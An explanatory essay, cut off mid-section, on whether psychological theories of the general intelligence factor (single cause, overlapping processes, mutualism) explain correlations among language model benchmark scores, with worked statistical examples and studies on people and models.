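# Do explanations of the general intelligence factor apply to language model benchmarks?

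## What a general factor is, in people and in language models

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to have a good memory, react quickly and solve spatial puzzles well. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a single statistical dimension called the general factor of intelligence, or g. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a similar pattern. A model that scores well on school mathematics usually scores well on law, medicine and programming too. The question is whether the explanations psychologists have proposed for g also explain the pattern in language models.

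The pattern is hardly in doubt in either people or language models. Researchers have argued for more than a century about its cause in people, where g may be a single power of the mind or a by-product of many separate ones. The results for language models can similarly be read as evidence of one capability or of several that happen to rise together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variation in the scores of recent leading models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single capability number per model predicts test scores well, but also points to an analysis in which a second number identifies models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

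### Correlation and Spearman's finding

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together across the same test-takers. The calculation multiplies each person's distance from the average on one test by their distance from the average on the other, then adds up the products. People who are above average on both tests, or below average on both, contribute positive products. Dividing the total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances keeps r between −1 and 1. The square of r is the share of the variance in one test's scores (their average squared distance from the mean) that a straight-line prediction from the other test can account for, so an r of 0.7 corresponds to about half.

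In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman applied this measure to boys at a preparatory school. He took their examination rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics, adjusted them for age, and added a ranking for musical talent and a test of pitch. In the pitch test, he sounded two notes and each boy wrote down which was higher. Thirty-three boys completed it, but his main figures for pitch come from the twenty-two who were taking music lessons, because musical practice improves pitch discrimination. The table gives his correlations, and its last row comes from fitting a modern one-factor model to them.

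| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, which psychologists now call a positive manifold. Each subject's correlations with the others also fall in nearly the same order, from classics at the top to music at the bottom. The one exception is maths, which correlates less with pitch than with music. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they share "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". His wording allows for a large and miscellaneous group of functions, a possibility his critics soon took up.

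He also saw that measurement error lowers the correlation between tests. If a test gives the same person a different score each time, part of the score is noise, which doesn't correlate with anything. His correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected correlation is 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1. This is the correct value because both were aiming at the same bands.

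The positive manifold has held up in samples much larger than a few dozen schoolboys, though the correlations are lower than the average of 0.61 for these fifteen. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives 0.45 to 0.50 as the usual average correlation between human ability tests, and 40 to 50% as the usual share of variance for the general factor. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) puts that share at 40 to 60%.

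### Factors, loadings and components

A factor is a variable that nobody has measured directly and that a statistical model introduces to account for correlations among variables that somebody has. In the simplest version, with every test rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the model is

score on test j = (loading of test j × F) + (a part specific to test j).

Each test-taker has one value of F, which contributes to every test score. The specific parts of the scores, which include measurement error, are unrelated to F and to one another, so a test's loading is its correlation with F.

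The correlation between any two tests therefore equals the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, classics and music have loadings of 0.96 and 0.65, so the predicted correlation is 0.62, and the observed one is 0.63. The fit is worse for French and pitch, with a predicted correlation of 0.59 and an observed one of 0.65. The model also implies that among boys with the same F, skill at French would be uncorrelated with skill at mathematics. The square of a test's loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for. The average share across all the tests here is 63%.

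Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis and often gives similar numbers, but it involves no hidden variable. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores. The first component uses the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible across test-takers, with the overall size of the weights fixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a factor model gives each benchmark its own error term, whereas a component analysis has none, so quirks of individual benchmarks can affect the estimate of a model's capability. Borsboom (2006), a psychometrician, points out that component scores result from test scores in the same way that a total mark results from the marks for each question. A component therefore cannot cause the test scores, whereas a factor could, although a good fit does not prove that it does.

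An idealised case makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value r. The first component then gives them equal weights. Each row of the full correlation table contains a single 1 (the test with itself) and k − 1 copies of r, so it adds up to 1 + (k − 1)r. That sum is the component's eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures when one test counts as one unit. The k tests have k units between them, so the component's share is

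(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests of language models. With that value, the formula gives 9.03/12, or about 75%. With a typical human correlation of 0.47, it gives 6.17/12, or about 51%.

The formula can be rewritten as r + (1 − r)/k, so the first component always accounts for somewhat more than r, and the excess grows as the number of tests shrinks. With five tests instead of twelve, the human value of 0.47 gives 58%. Five tests with no correlation at all would still give 20%. A one-factor model of the same idealised data gives every test a loading of √r and the factor a share of exactly r, which is 73% for language models and 47% for people. Percentages from the two methods, or from test batteries of different sizes, are therefore not directly comparable. Ilić and Gignac report a lower figure for their general factor, 66%, partly because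 their model assigns some of the shared variance to a narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

If twelve tests correlate with each other at 0.73, the first component accounts for 75% of the variance, whatever caused the correlations. The size of that component therefore adds no further evidence about their cause.

Researchers still have to decide how many factors to keep, because even random numbers yield a largest component. The common method is parallel analysis. The analyst generates many random tables the same size as the real one, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all of those from the random tables. In *One Capability or Many?* the first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79 from random data, and no other factor passed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also kept a single factor, which explained 75% of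 the variance, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The method is useful, but Ilić and Gignac cite research in which it picked the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

### Models in place of people

Developers make a language model by training a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. They and others compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems. HellaSwag gives the start of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a reluctant dog, and asks which of four continuations is the most plausible. Scores on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.58 across the 591 models that Ilić and Gignac analysed, even though the tasks seem to have little in common.

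Researchers apply factor analysis to language models by replacing people with models and tests with benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) arranges the data in a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark, where each cell holds the percentage the model got right. The mathematics is then the same as for people's test scores.

The set of models whose scores enter the analysis (the model population) is much less like a sample of people. Krakauer notes that models are not independent draws. Firms build each one to improve on the last, using overlapping collections of text and with known benchmarks in mind. If a firm invests in mathematics, coding and law at the same time, its models' scores in all three will rise together even if the abilities are unconnected (the developer-effort explanation). It is also unclear which models count as separate test-takers.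 Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 for their main analysis, because many of the rest were slight variants of one another. Models are not all tested on the same benchmarks, either. Krakauer's matrix covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, and more than half of its cells are empty, largely because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models predate the new ones.

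### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

In discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "general intelligence" usually means a level of ability, roughly that of a capable human across all kinds of tasks. In psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, it means a pattern of correlation between test scores. Ilić and Gignac follow an earlier proposal that AI researchers should adopt the psychometric sense, on the grounds that the human general factor appears among people of every level of ability. When Krakauer writes that AI models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms", he is describing correlations between their scores, not claiming that they match human beings.

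Either sense can apply without the other. Adding ten points to every model's score on every benchmark would leave every correlation unchanged. A group of weak models can have a strong general factor. A single system that beat all humans at everything would count as AGI on most definitions, but correlations can't be calculated from one system. High scores can even erase the factor, because a benchmark on which all models approach full marks no longer separates them and, as Krakauer observes, becomes useless for factor analysis.

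### Differences between systems and abilities within them

A general factor describes how test-takers differ from one another, and it does not follow that it describes something at work inside each of them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) explains why with the example of Einstein taking an intelligence test. Given the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he perceives the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This explanation of his answer involves perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence, which comes in only when someone asks why Einstein got more answers right than another test-taker, John.

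Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in g could cause differences in scores across a population, but deny that population data can show g acting within one person. They use height as a comparison. A taller man can reach a shelf that Einstein can't, but Einstein can reach it in platform shoes, so height has the same effect within one person as it does between people. Nobody had shown that this was true of intelligence. They also cite simulations in which individuals had different factor structures, some with one factor and some with more, yet a model with only one or two factors fitted the differences between individuals extremely well.

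Weinberger objected to this position in 2015, arguing that if a hidden variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?*, crediting the argument with spelling out the strong assumptions that hidden-variable models need. If Weinberger is right, anyone who treats a general factor as a cause needs evidence from within individual test-takers, because correlations across test-takers are not enough.

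Factor analysis measures differences between language models, so it could not detect an ability that every model had to the same degree, even if each model relied on it heavily. A strong general factor could also appear among models that had no general-purpose reasoning ability. But a language model, unlike a person, can be copied, so researchers can train a copy further on a single skill and test it again on everything else.

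What they should expect to find depends on why test scores correlate, and psychologists have three main explanations. In the single-cause account, one underlying property affects performance on every test. In the sampling account, which Godfrey Thomson put forward against Spearman in 1916, each test draws on many small processes, and tests correlate because they share some of those processes. In the mutualism account, abilities that start out separate help one another grow, so people who are strong in one tend to become strong in the others. Conway and colleagues describe the underlying choice as whether g causes the correlations or results from them, and only the single-cause account makes it the cause.

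## Three mechanisms that produce the same general factor

Psychologists have turned each of the three accounts into a small mathematical model. The models describe very different causes, but with suitable parameter values they predict identical correlations. Factor analysis uses only correlations, so it cannot then distinguish between the models. They do make different predictions about how raising one ability would affect the others.

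### One cause behind every score

The single-cause model is the one-factor model of the previous section plus the claim that the factor is a cause. For test j,

xⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

Here λⱼ (lambda) is the loading, eⱼ is the part specific to the test, and the common cause g, like the scores, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. To see why the correlation between tests j and k is the product of their loadings, multiply the two scores together and average over test-takers. The product has four terms. Three of them contain a specific part, and these average to zero because the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another. The remaining term is λⱼλₖg², and g² averages 1, so

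rⱼₖ = λⱼλₖ

This formula implies that if test 1 correlates with test 3 twice as strongly as test 2 does, it should also correlate with test 4 twice as strongly as test 2 does. Both ratios equal λ₁/λ₂, so r₁₃r₂₄ − r₁₄r₂₃ should be zero. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) recounts that Spearman calculated these "tetrads" throughout his correlation tables to test for a general factor.

The formula doesn't specify what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists later candidates, including processing speed, working memory and brain size, none of which has won general acceptance.

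### Overlapping samples of small processes

In 1916 Thomson used dice experiments to show that Spearman's pattern could appear without g. In the mature version of his model, the mind contains a large number N of small, independent processes, which he called bonds. Test j uses each bond with probability pⱼ, and a score is the sum of the test-taker's strengths on the bonds that the test uses. Thomson never specified what a bond was. He described it as "some very simple aspect of the causal background", and allowed that some bonds might be inherited and others learned.

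Suppose that the strength of each process varies across people with a variance of 1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so scores on test j have a variance of about pⱼN. Tests j and k have about pⱼpₖN processes in common, and only these contribute to the covariance, the average product of the two scores' distances from their means. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

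rⱼₖ ≈ pⱼpₖN / √(pⱼN × pₖN) = √(pⱼpₖ)

This is Spearman's formula with √pⱼ as the loading, so the tetrads are near zero too. They are not exactly zero because the overlap between two tests depends partly on chance. With 1,000 processes and 640 per test, the correlations typically differ from 0.64 by about 0.01. With 25 processes and 16 per test, they typically differ from it by about 0.07.

Tests can all correlate with one another even if no process is common to all of them. If each of twenty tests uses a random 64% of the processes, the chance that all twenty use any given one is 0.64²⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. In a pool of 1,000 processes, there would probably be none that all twenty tests use, yet every pair of tests would still correlate at about 0.64. The essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) describes how to make 2,766 independent abilities look like one factor.

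In the sampling account, tests correlate because each one measures more than one attribute. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) that the correlations would disappear if psychologists could build tests that each measured a single attribute. In the other two accounts, such tests would still correlate.

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's model after decades of neglect. A sequel, *Measuring mental capacity*, shows how to fit the model to data and describes it as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two models imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

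Tredoux objects that Thomson restated Spearman's theory instead of refuting it. Thomson gave each test a "richness", the share pⱼ, which plays the same role in his formula as the loading does in Spearman's. Tredoux argues that a pool of bonds that can all contribute to any test is just general ability divided into parts. He adds that the steps of a complex problem depend on one another, so a mind needs some way to organise them, and a larger number of independent bonds would not provide one.

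The complaint about the formula is fair for correlations. But the two theories make different predictions when someone changes part of the pool, because a pool of separate processes, unlike a single quantity, can improve one process at a time.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Mutualism proposes that mental abilities are correlated because they improve one another. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues introduce the idea with an analogy. An ecologist who measures the water quality, plants and animals of several lakes may find that lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others. This could happen because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another, even if there is no hidden quantity of general lake quality.

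The model borrows its equations from population biology. The strength of ability i, written xᵢ, changes over time at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first term describes S-shaped growth that proceeds at a speed set by aᵢ and levels off at the ability's own limit, Kᵢ. The second term adds the boost from every other ability j, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from j to i. The links are the same for everyone, but the speeds, limits and starting values differ from person to person. A person's limit for one ability is unrelated to their limit for another.

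Growth stops when the right-hand side equals zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ then gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. With all the abilities in one column x, all the limits in a column K and all the links in a table M, this becomes x = K + Mx, so

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The growth speeds and starting values have dropped out, so they have no effect on where a person finishes.

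The inverse matrix equals I + M + M² + M³ + ⋯. In order, the terms represent an ability's own limit, the direct help it gets from other abilities, the help that reaches it through one intermediate ability, and the help that comes through longer chains. If the links are too strong, the series has no finite sum and the abilities grow without bound. With weaker positive links, each person's final level on every ability depends partly on the same set of limits, so the abilities correlate positively even though the limits are independent.

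Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. With independent limits and no links, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When they made the limits correlate at 0.5, still without links, the usual general factor appeared. When they made the limits independent again and set every link to 0.05, the correlations were also close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well.

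The result was much the same when the links varied at random and about 5% of them were negative. In another simulation, the abilities formed four groups of four, with links of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. Fitting those data required four factors, which correlated with one another and so gave a general factor above them. Psychologists find the same layered structure in human test scores, where g sits above narrower factors such as verbal and spatial ability.

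### Five tests that all correlate at 0.64

To compare the three models, suppose a very large number of test-takers sit five tests that measure without error, and that every score has a standard deviation of 1. Each setting in the table makes all ten correlations between pairs of tests equal to 0.64.

| Account | Setting | Correlation between any two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Every loading λ is 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
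| Sampling | Every test uses a share p = 0.64 of the processes | √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.64 |
| Mutualism | Every link m is 0.158 | 1.33/2.07 = 0.64 |

In the mutualism example, five abilities are linked to one another with equal strength, m = 0.158, so the matrix (I − M)⁻¹ has 1.234 in each diagonal cell and 0.371 everywhere else. A person's final level on test 1 is therefore 1.234 times their limit for that test plus 0.371 times each of the other four limits. If the limits are independent and have a variance of 1, the variance of a score is 1.234² + 4 × 0.371², or about 2.07, and the covariance of two scores is 2 × 1.234 × 0.371 + 3 × 0.371², or about 1.33. Growth stops only if 4m is less than 1, and here it is 0.63.

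Given any of the three sets of scores, factor analysis returns one factor with a loading of 0.8 on every test and 64% of the variance. A larger sample would not help distinguish the mechanisms, because all three predict the same correlations. Attributing the remaining 36% of each test's variance to skills that only that test requires fits the single-cause account but not the sampling account. In the sampling account with 1,000 processes, test 1 uses 640 and shares all but about 11 of them with at least one other test.

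Mutualism with equal links produces exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Other patterns of links produce detectable differences. Van der Maas and colleagues note that if the helpful links form a circle, no factor model reproduces the correlations. A poor fit could therefore be evidence against a particular version of an account, but a good fit is little help in choosing between accounts. Research on personality and mental illness has the same problem. Van Bork observes that arguments for a general factor in those fields mostly rest on comparing statistical models that are almost indistinguishable.

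The scores may contain information that their correlations leave out, and *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking for it in the scores' geometry. If a single factor determines everyone's expected scores on five tests, those scores lie along a straight line in five-dimensional space. If hundreds of processes determine them, they can spread in every direction. The method is attractive for language models because researchers can average away much of the noise by asking a model many questions. But a stable skill specific to one test would also move scores off the line, so the method can separate these accounts only if the test-specific parts of the scores are only noise.

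### Raising one test by one standard deviation

Under all three accounts, if someone happens to score one standard deviation above average on test 1, the best guess for their score on each of the other tests is 0.64 standard deviations above average. The accounts differ on what happens when an experimenter deliberately raises the score on test 1, and the result depends on what the experimenter changed.

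| Account | What the experimenter raises | Gain on each other test |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Only the part specific to test 1 | 0 |
| Single cause | The common cause, g | 1 |
| Sampling | Only processes that no other test uses | 0 |
| Sampling | All the processes that test 1 uses, equally | 0.64 |
| Mutualism | Only the limit K for test 1, with time for the others to grow | 0.30 |

In the single-cause model, g has to rise by 1/0.8 = 1.25 to raise the score on test 1 by 1. The other tests also have loadings of 0.8, so their scores rise by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 too. Practice that improves only the specific part of test 1 does not change the other scores.

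In the sampling model with 1,000 processes, a test score is the sum of 640 of them, so its standard deviation is √640, or about 25.3. A gain of one standard deviation on test 1, spread evenly over its 640 processes, raises each by about 0.04. Another test uses about 410 of the same processes, so it gains about 16.2, or 0.64 of a standard deviation. People who happen to score one standard deviation above average on test 1 also score 0.64 of a standard deviation above average on the other test, on average, because they too are slightly stronger than average in each process that test 1 uses and average in the rest.

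If the improvement is uneven and affects only the 410 processes that tests 1 and 2 share, test 2 gains as much as test 1. If it affects only the 11 that test 1 alone uses, the other tests gain nothing, but each of those processes would have to improve by more than two standard deviations. The sampling account therefore allows almost any amount of transfer and makes a definite prediction only when researchers know which processes have changed.

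Under mutualism, a higher limit for test 1 raises the other tests in stages. Once test 1 has risen by 1, it lifts each of the other four by 0.158. Each of those then gains another 0.075 from the improvement in the remaining three, and later rounds add less and less. The total gain y for each of the four satisfies y = 0.158 + 3 × 0.158 × y, so y = 0.158/0.526, or 0.30. About a fifth of test 1's own rise comes from the other abilities' effect on it.

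The gain of 0.30 is specific to five abilities. With 16 equally linked abilities that still correlate at 0.64, the links are weaker and the gain falls to 0.22. With 100 abilities it is 0.11, because each ability is helped by so many others that no single one matters much. An experiment that trained one narrow skill and found very little transfer would therefore be weak evidence against mutualism, unless there were reason to think there were few separate abilities.

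Timing can also distinguish sampling from mutualism. If sampling is right, improving a process that several tests use should raise scores on all of them at once. Under mutualism, abilities help each other grow, so improving one should improve the others gradually, and only while they can still develop. Mutualism also implies that if an experimenter pushes an ability above its equilibrium without changing its limit or any of the links between abilities, the gain will fade.

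Van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a common cause, overlapping processes and mutualism could all contribute to human intelligence. A measured gain of 0.30 on the other tests could come from mutualism, from partly shared processes, or from training that raised a common cause a little and a specific skill a lot. We can't tell which from the size of the gain alone.

### Process overlap theory

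Thomson's bonds are all alike, and any test may use any of them. In 2016, Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory, a more specific sampling theory. It distinguishes processes specific to one domain, such as spatial or verbal ones, from executive processes, which direct attention, keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Tests in every domain sample the executive processes, but no single process is necessary for every question on every test. Conway and colleagues describe executive attention as a central bottleneck on performance.

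The bottleneck is a matter of multiplication. In a simplified version of the theory's formula, the probability of answering a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(G − b)) × 1/(1 + e^−(S − c))

where G is the combined strength of the executive processes that the question requires, and S is the combined strength of the domain-specific ones. The difficulty of the question on each side is b or c, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1. Within a domain, a strong process can make up for a weak one, because the model adds their strengths together. Across domains it cannot, because a low value for either fraction keeps the whole product low.

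On a spatial question with both difficulties set at 0, a person with an executive strength of −2 gets a first fraction of 0.12, so no amount of spatial skill can raise their chance of a correct answer above 12%. Raising this person's spatial strength from 0 to 2 improves the chance from 6% to about 10%. The same improvement in someone with an executive strength of 2 raises it from 44% to 78%. The benefit of a specific skill therefore depends on executive strength. In Thomson's version, where processes add up, an improvement in one process helps everyone equally.

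Conway and colleagues used a simulation to test whether this mechanism could generate g. Each of 1,000 simulated people had 200 independent processes, 50 of them executive and 50 each for verbal, spatial and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). They took nine tests of 100 questions each. A verbal or spatial question used about 6 executive processes and 14 from its own domain, while a fluid reasoning question used about 14 executive processes and 6 from its own. In 200 runs, a model with three narrower factors and g above them fitted the scores well. Measures of three separate kinds of executive process each accounted for about 16% of the variance in g.

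The simulation's designers call it a proof of concept, and they built it on the assumption that the executive processes are independent. If people who were good at ignoring distractions were always equally good at switching tasks and holding a goal in mind, these processes would behave as one quantity, and process overlap theory would be hard to tell from a single-cause account. It would still differ from Thomson's theory in predicting large transfer from executive training and small transfer from training in one domain.

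### A factor as a cause or as a summary

These models suggest two readings of a general factor. On a reflective reading, the factor represents a real property that causes the scores. On a formative reading, the scores, or the abilities behind them, make up the factor. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing mediocre thermometers with an economic index. A factor analysis of the thermometers' readings recovers temperature, which caused them to rise together. An economic index summarises how well many companies are doing, but a rise in the index does not make the companies succeed.

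Only the single-cause account needs the reflective reading. A formative factor explains nothing by itself, so the other accounts need a mechanism, either overlap or mutual help. Under these accounts, people can get the same general score for different reasons. In the mutualism model, one person may do well because of high limits for memory, another because of high limits for language, and a third because none of their limits are low. Kovacs and Conway (2019) apply the formative reading to IQ, treating it as an index of specific abilities instead of a measurement of one general ability.

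The choice can change what researchers conclude from the same data. An earlier study had found that a reflective g, based on American college admission tests, accounted for nearly all the differences in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021) analysed scores from 278 students in an enlarged version of that dataset. They treated g as a composite of the mathematics, English and reading tests and removed the contribution of one test at a time. Their results suggested that the language tests, and not just general ability, explained the relationship. But two of the three tests were verbal, which made the composite a narrow basis for either kind of g.

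### What the parts could be in a language model

Psychologists devised these explanations for people, so applying them to language models takes some interpretation. In the single-cause explanation, g has to be a property that has one value per language model and affects its score on every benchmark. A natural candidate is how accurately the model predicts text, which tends to improve with a larger network and more training data. The specific parts would then include familiarity with a benchmark's format and practice on similar questions.

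Model size might be a common cause of benchmark scores even if nothing inside the model corresponds to a general ability. A larger network might score better on everything because each of its thousands of separate skills is a little stronger. In the mutualism equations, this is the simulation in which the skills' limits correlate and the links between skills are zero. Enlarging the network would then raise all the scores together, but training a finished model on one skill might improve only that skill.

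In the sampling account, the bonds could be small pieces of knowledge and computation that the network reuses across tasks. A school arithmetic problem requires a model to interpret the question, keep track of several quantities, calculate, and give the answer in the expected form. A question about a drug dose requires most of the same operations. The account also requires these operations to vary independently across models, so that some models are good at tracking quantities and poor at calculating, and others the reverse. If every operation improved with model size, size would explain the correlations without any overlap between tasks.

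Process overlap theory suggests looking for operations that could limit performance on almost any benchmark. Plausible examples are following instructions, finding the relevant passage in a long document, and keeping to a goal over many steps. A model might know a great deal of law and still fail a legal benchmark because it loses track of the question. Fixing such a weakness would raise scores in many fields, especially those where the model already had the specialist knowledge.

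Under mutualism, training is the period of growth. An ability's limit K is the level it would reach from the training data for that ability alone. A link in M is the transfer from one ability to another while the network is learning. For example, practice at programming might make mathematics easier to learn, and vice versa. The links need not be equally strong in both directions.

The equations fit language models imperfectly. All of a model's abilities share one set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A larger network has more room for every ability, so the limits on different abilities may correlate. Abilities also compete for that room, so some of the links between them may be negative. Developers also choose when to stop training, so a model may never reach the equilibrium that the equations describe.

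The prediction about timing is clear for a finished model because its weights normally stay fixed. If researchers give such a model a calculator, sampling predicts an immediate gain on every benchmark that involves arithmetic. Mutualism predicts no gains on other benchmarks until training resumes, because abilities can improve one another only while the weights are changing.

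## How the three accounts have been tested on people

All three accounts can predict the same correlations, so psychologists have turned to other evidence, such as the effects of brain damage and how children's abilities develop. Most of their tests have a counterpart for language models, and several would be easier to run on a model than on a person.

### Narrow tests and brain damage

Van der Maas and colleagues summarise objections to the sampling account raised by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. In Thomson's model, a test's loading depends on the share of the mind's processes that it uses, so a very narrow test should have a low loading. Jensen and Eysenck claimed that some narrow tests have high loadings. They also thought that some correlations were higher or lower than the account predicts. Scanning a display and scanning one's memory seem unrelated, but scores on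 them sometimes correlate highly. Repeating digits forwards and backwards seem closely related, but scores on them often correlate only modestly.

Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust, and Kovacs and Conway argue that a sampling theory can predict specific patterns of correlation. For example, repeating digits backwards plausibly requires much more executive attention than repeating them forwards. The reply is reasonable, but a theorist who sees a test's correlations before deciding which processes it uses can explain any pattern. With a language model, researchers could first record which parts of the network are active on each benchmark, then check whether benchmarks that share more active parts correlate more strongly.

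Jensen and Eysenck's other objection was that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. If every test draws on processes from all over the brain, damage anywhere should lower many scores a little. *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability* (Protzko and Colom, 2021) used this kind of evidence to compare the theories, because statistical fit could not distinguish them. Protzko and Colom concluded that damage to a small area of the cortex causes local deficits. In their view, this contradicts mutualism and process sampling. They considered it consistent with models that combine g with narrower factors, and possibly with one version of Thomson's bonds.

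Their verdict on mutualism seems too strong. In the mutualism equations, losing one ability weakens the others gradually, and only if abilities still support one another in adulthood. The effect could also be small. In the earlier example with 16 equally linked abilities, permanently lowering one by a standard deviation would eventually lower each of the others by only 0.22 standard deviations. Not all the evidence from patients is about isolated deficits, either. *Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* analysed 402 people with damage to specific areas of the brain and identified working memory as a key contributor to general ability. That would fit process overlap theory, but also a single-cause account in which the cause is working memory.

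Researchers can run a better-controlled version of this test on a language model by disabling chosen parts of the network and repeating every benchmark. They can compare the results with the intact model's scores, whereas doctors rarely have a patient's scores from before the injury.

### Whether the general factor strengthens in childhood

In the mutualism account, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they grow, so the general factor (g) should be weak in small children and strengthen with age. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, looked for this trend in the scores of 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. He measured the strength of g as the share of the variance in total scores that it accounts for. That share rose only slightly between ages 2.5 and about 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age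 group took.

The number of subtests matters because the parts of the scores specific to each test tend to cancel out when more tests are added together. If all the tests correlate at 0.47, g accounts for 82% of the variance in the total of five tests and 90% in the total of ten. Gignac concluded that he had failed to confirm mutualism, but acknowledged important limitations. A defender of mutualism could reply that children's abilities have already had time to influence one another by age two and a half. But if most of that process is over so early, it is odd that abilities would still drive each other's growth in the teens, as some researchers report.

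Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, analysed a much larger sample of 17,979 American pupils, who took tests up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade. The loadings on g showed no consistent trend. They went from 0.88 to 0.84 for mathematics, from 0.81 to 0.83 for reading, and from 0.72 to 0.60 for a test of working memory. The loading for the part of the mathematics score specific to mathematics rose from about zero to 0.38. This looks more like children applying a general ability to particular subjects than like separate abilities growing together. However, the analysis assumed one g for the whole period, so it could miss general gains or losses within it. Bardach and colleagues also cite a review of 21 studies that found some signs that the general factor strengthens in adolescents but no clear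 trend in children.

Gignac made another argument against mutualism in 2016. He reasoned that if abilities helped one another, narrower abilities should still correlate positively after the general factor was removed, but in several datasets they did not. In *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"* (2016), van der Maas and Kan used simulations to show that his main premise was wrong. For instance, mutualism leaves no such correlations when the links between abilities are equally strong.

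Developers can save copies of a language model throughout its training, so researchers with copies from enough models could calculate the correlations between benchmark scores at every stage, starting from no ability. But early copies guess at random on most benchmarks. Random guesses don't correlate, so a general factor that appeared as the models improved would not by itself favour mutualism.

### Whether vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow

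A more direct approach is to follow the same people and see whether strength in one ability predicts growth in another. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a reasoning test based on incomplete visual patterns. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took both tests again. The analysis modelled each person's gain as

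gain in reasoning = β × (reasoning at the start) + γ × (vocabulary at the start)

with a matching equation for vocabulary. Here β captures the tendency of high scorers to improve less, and γ is the coupling, the counterpart of a link in the mutualism equations. Mutualism predicts a positive γ in both directions. Investment theory, which holds that people use reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, predicts it only from reasoning to vocabulary. In the version of g theory that they tested, one factor lay behind both scores on each occasion, and there were no couplings.

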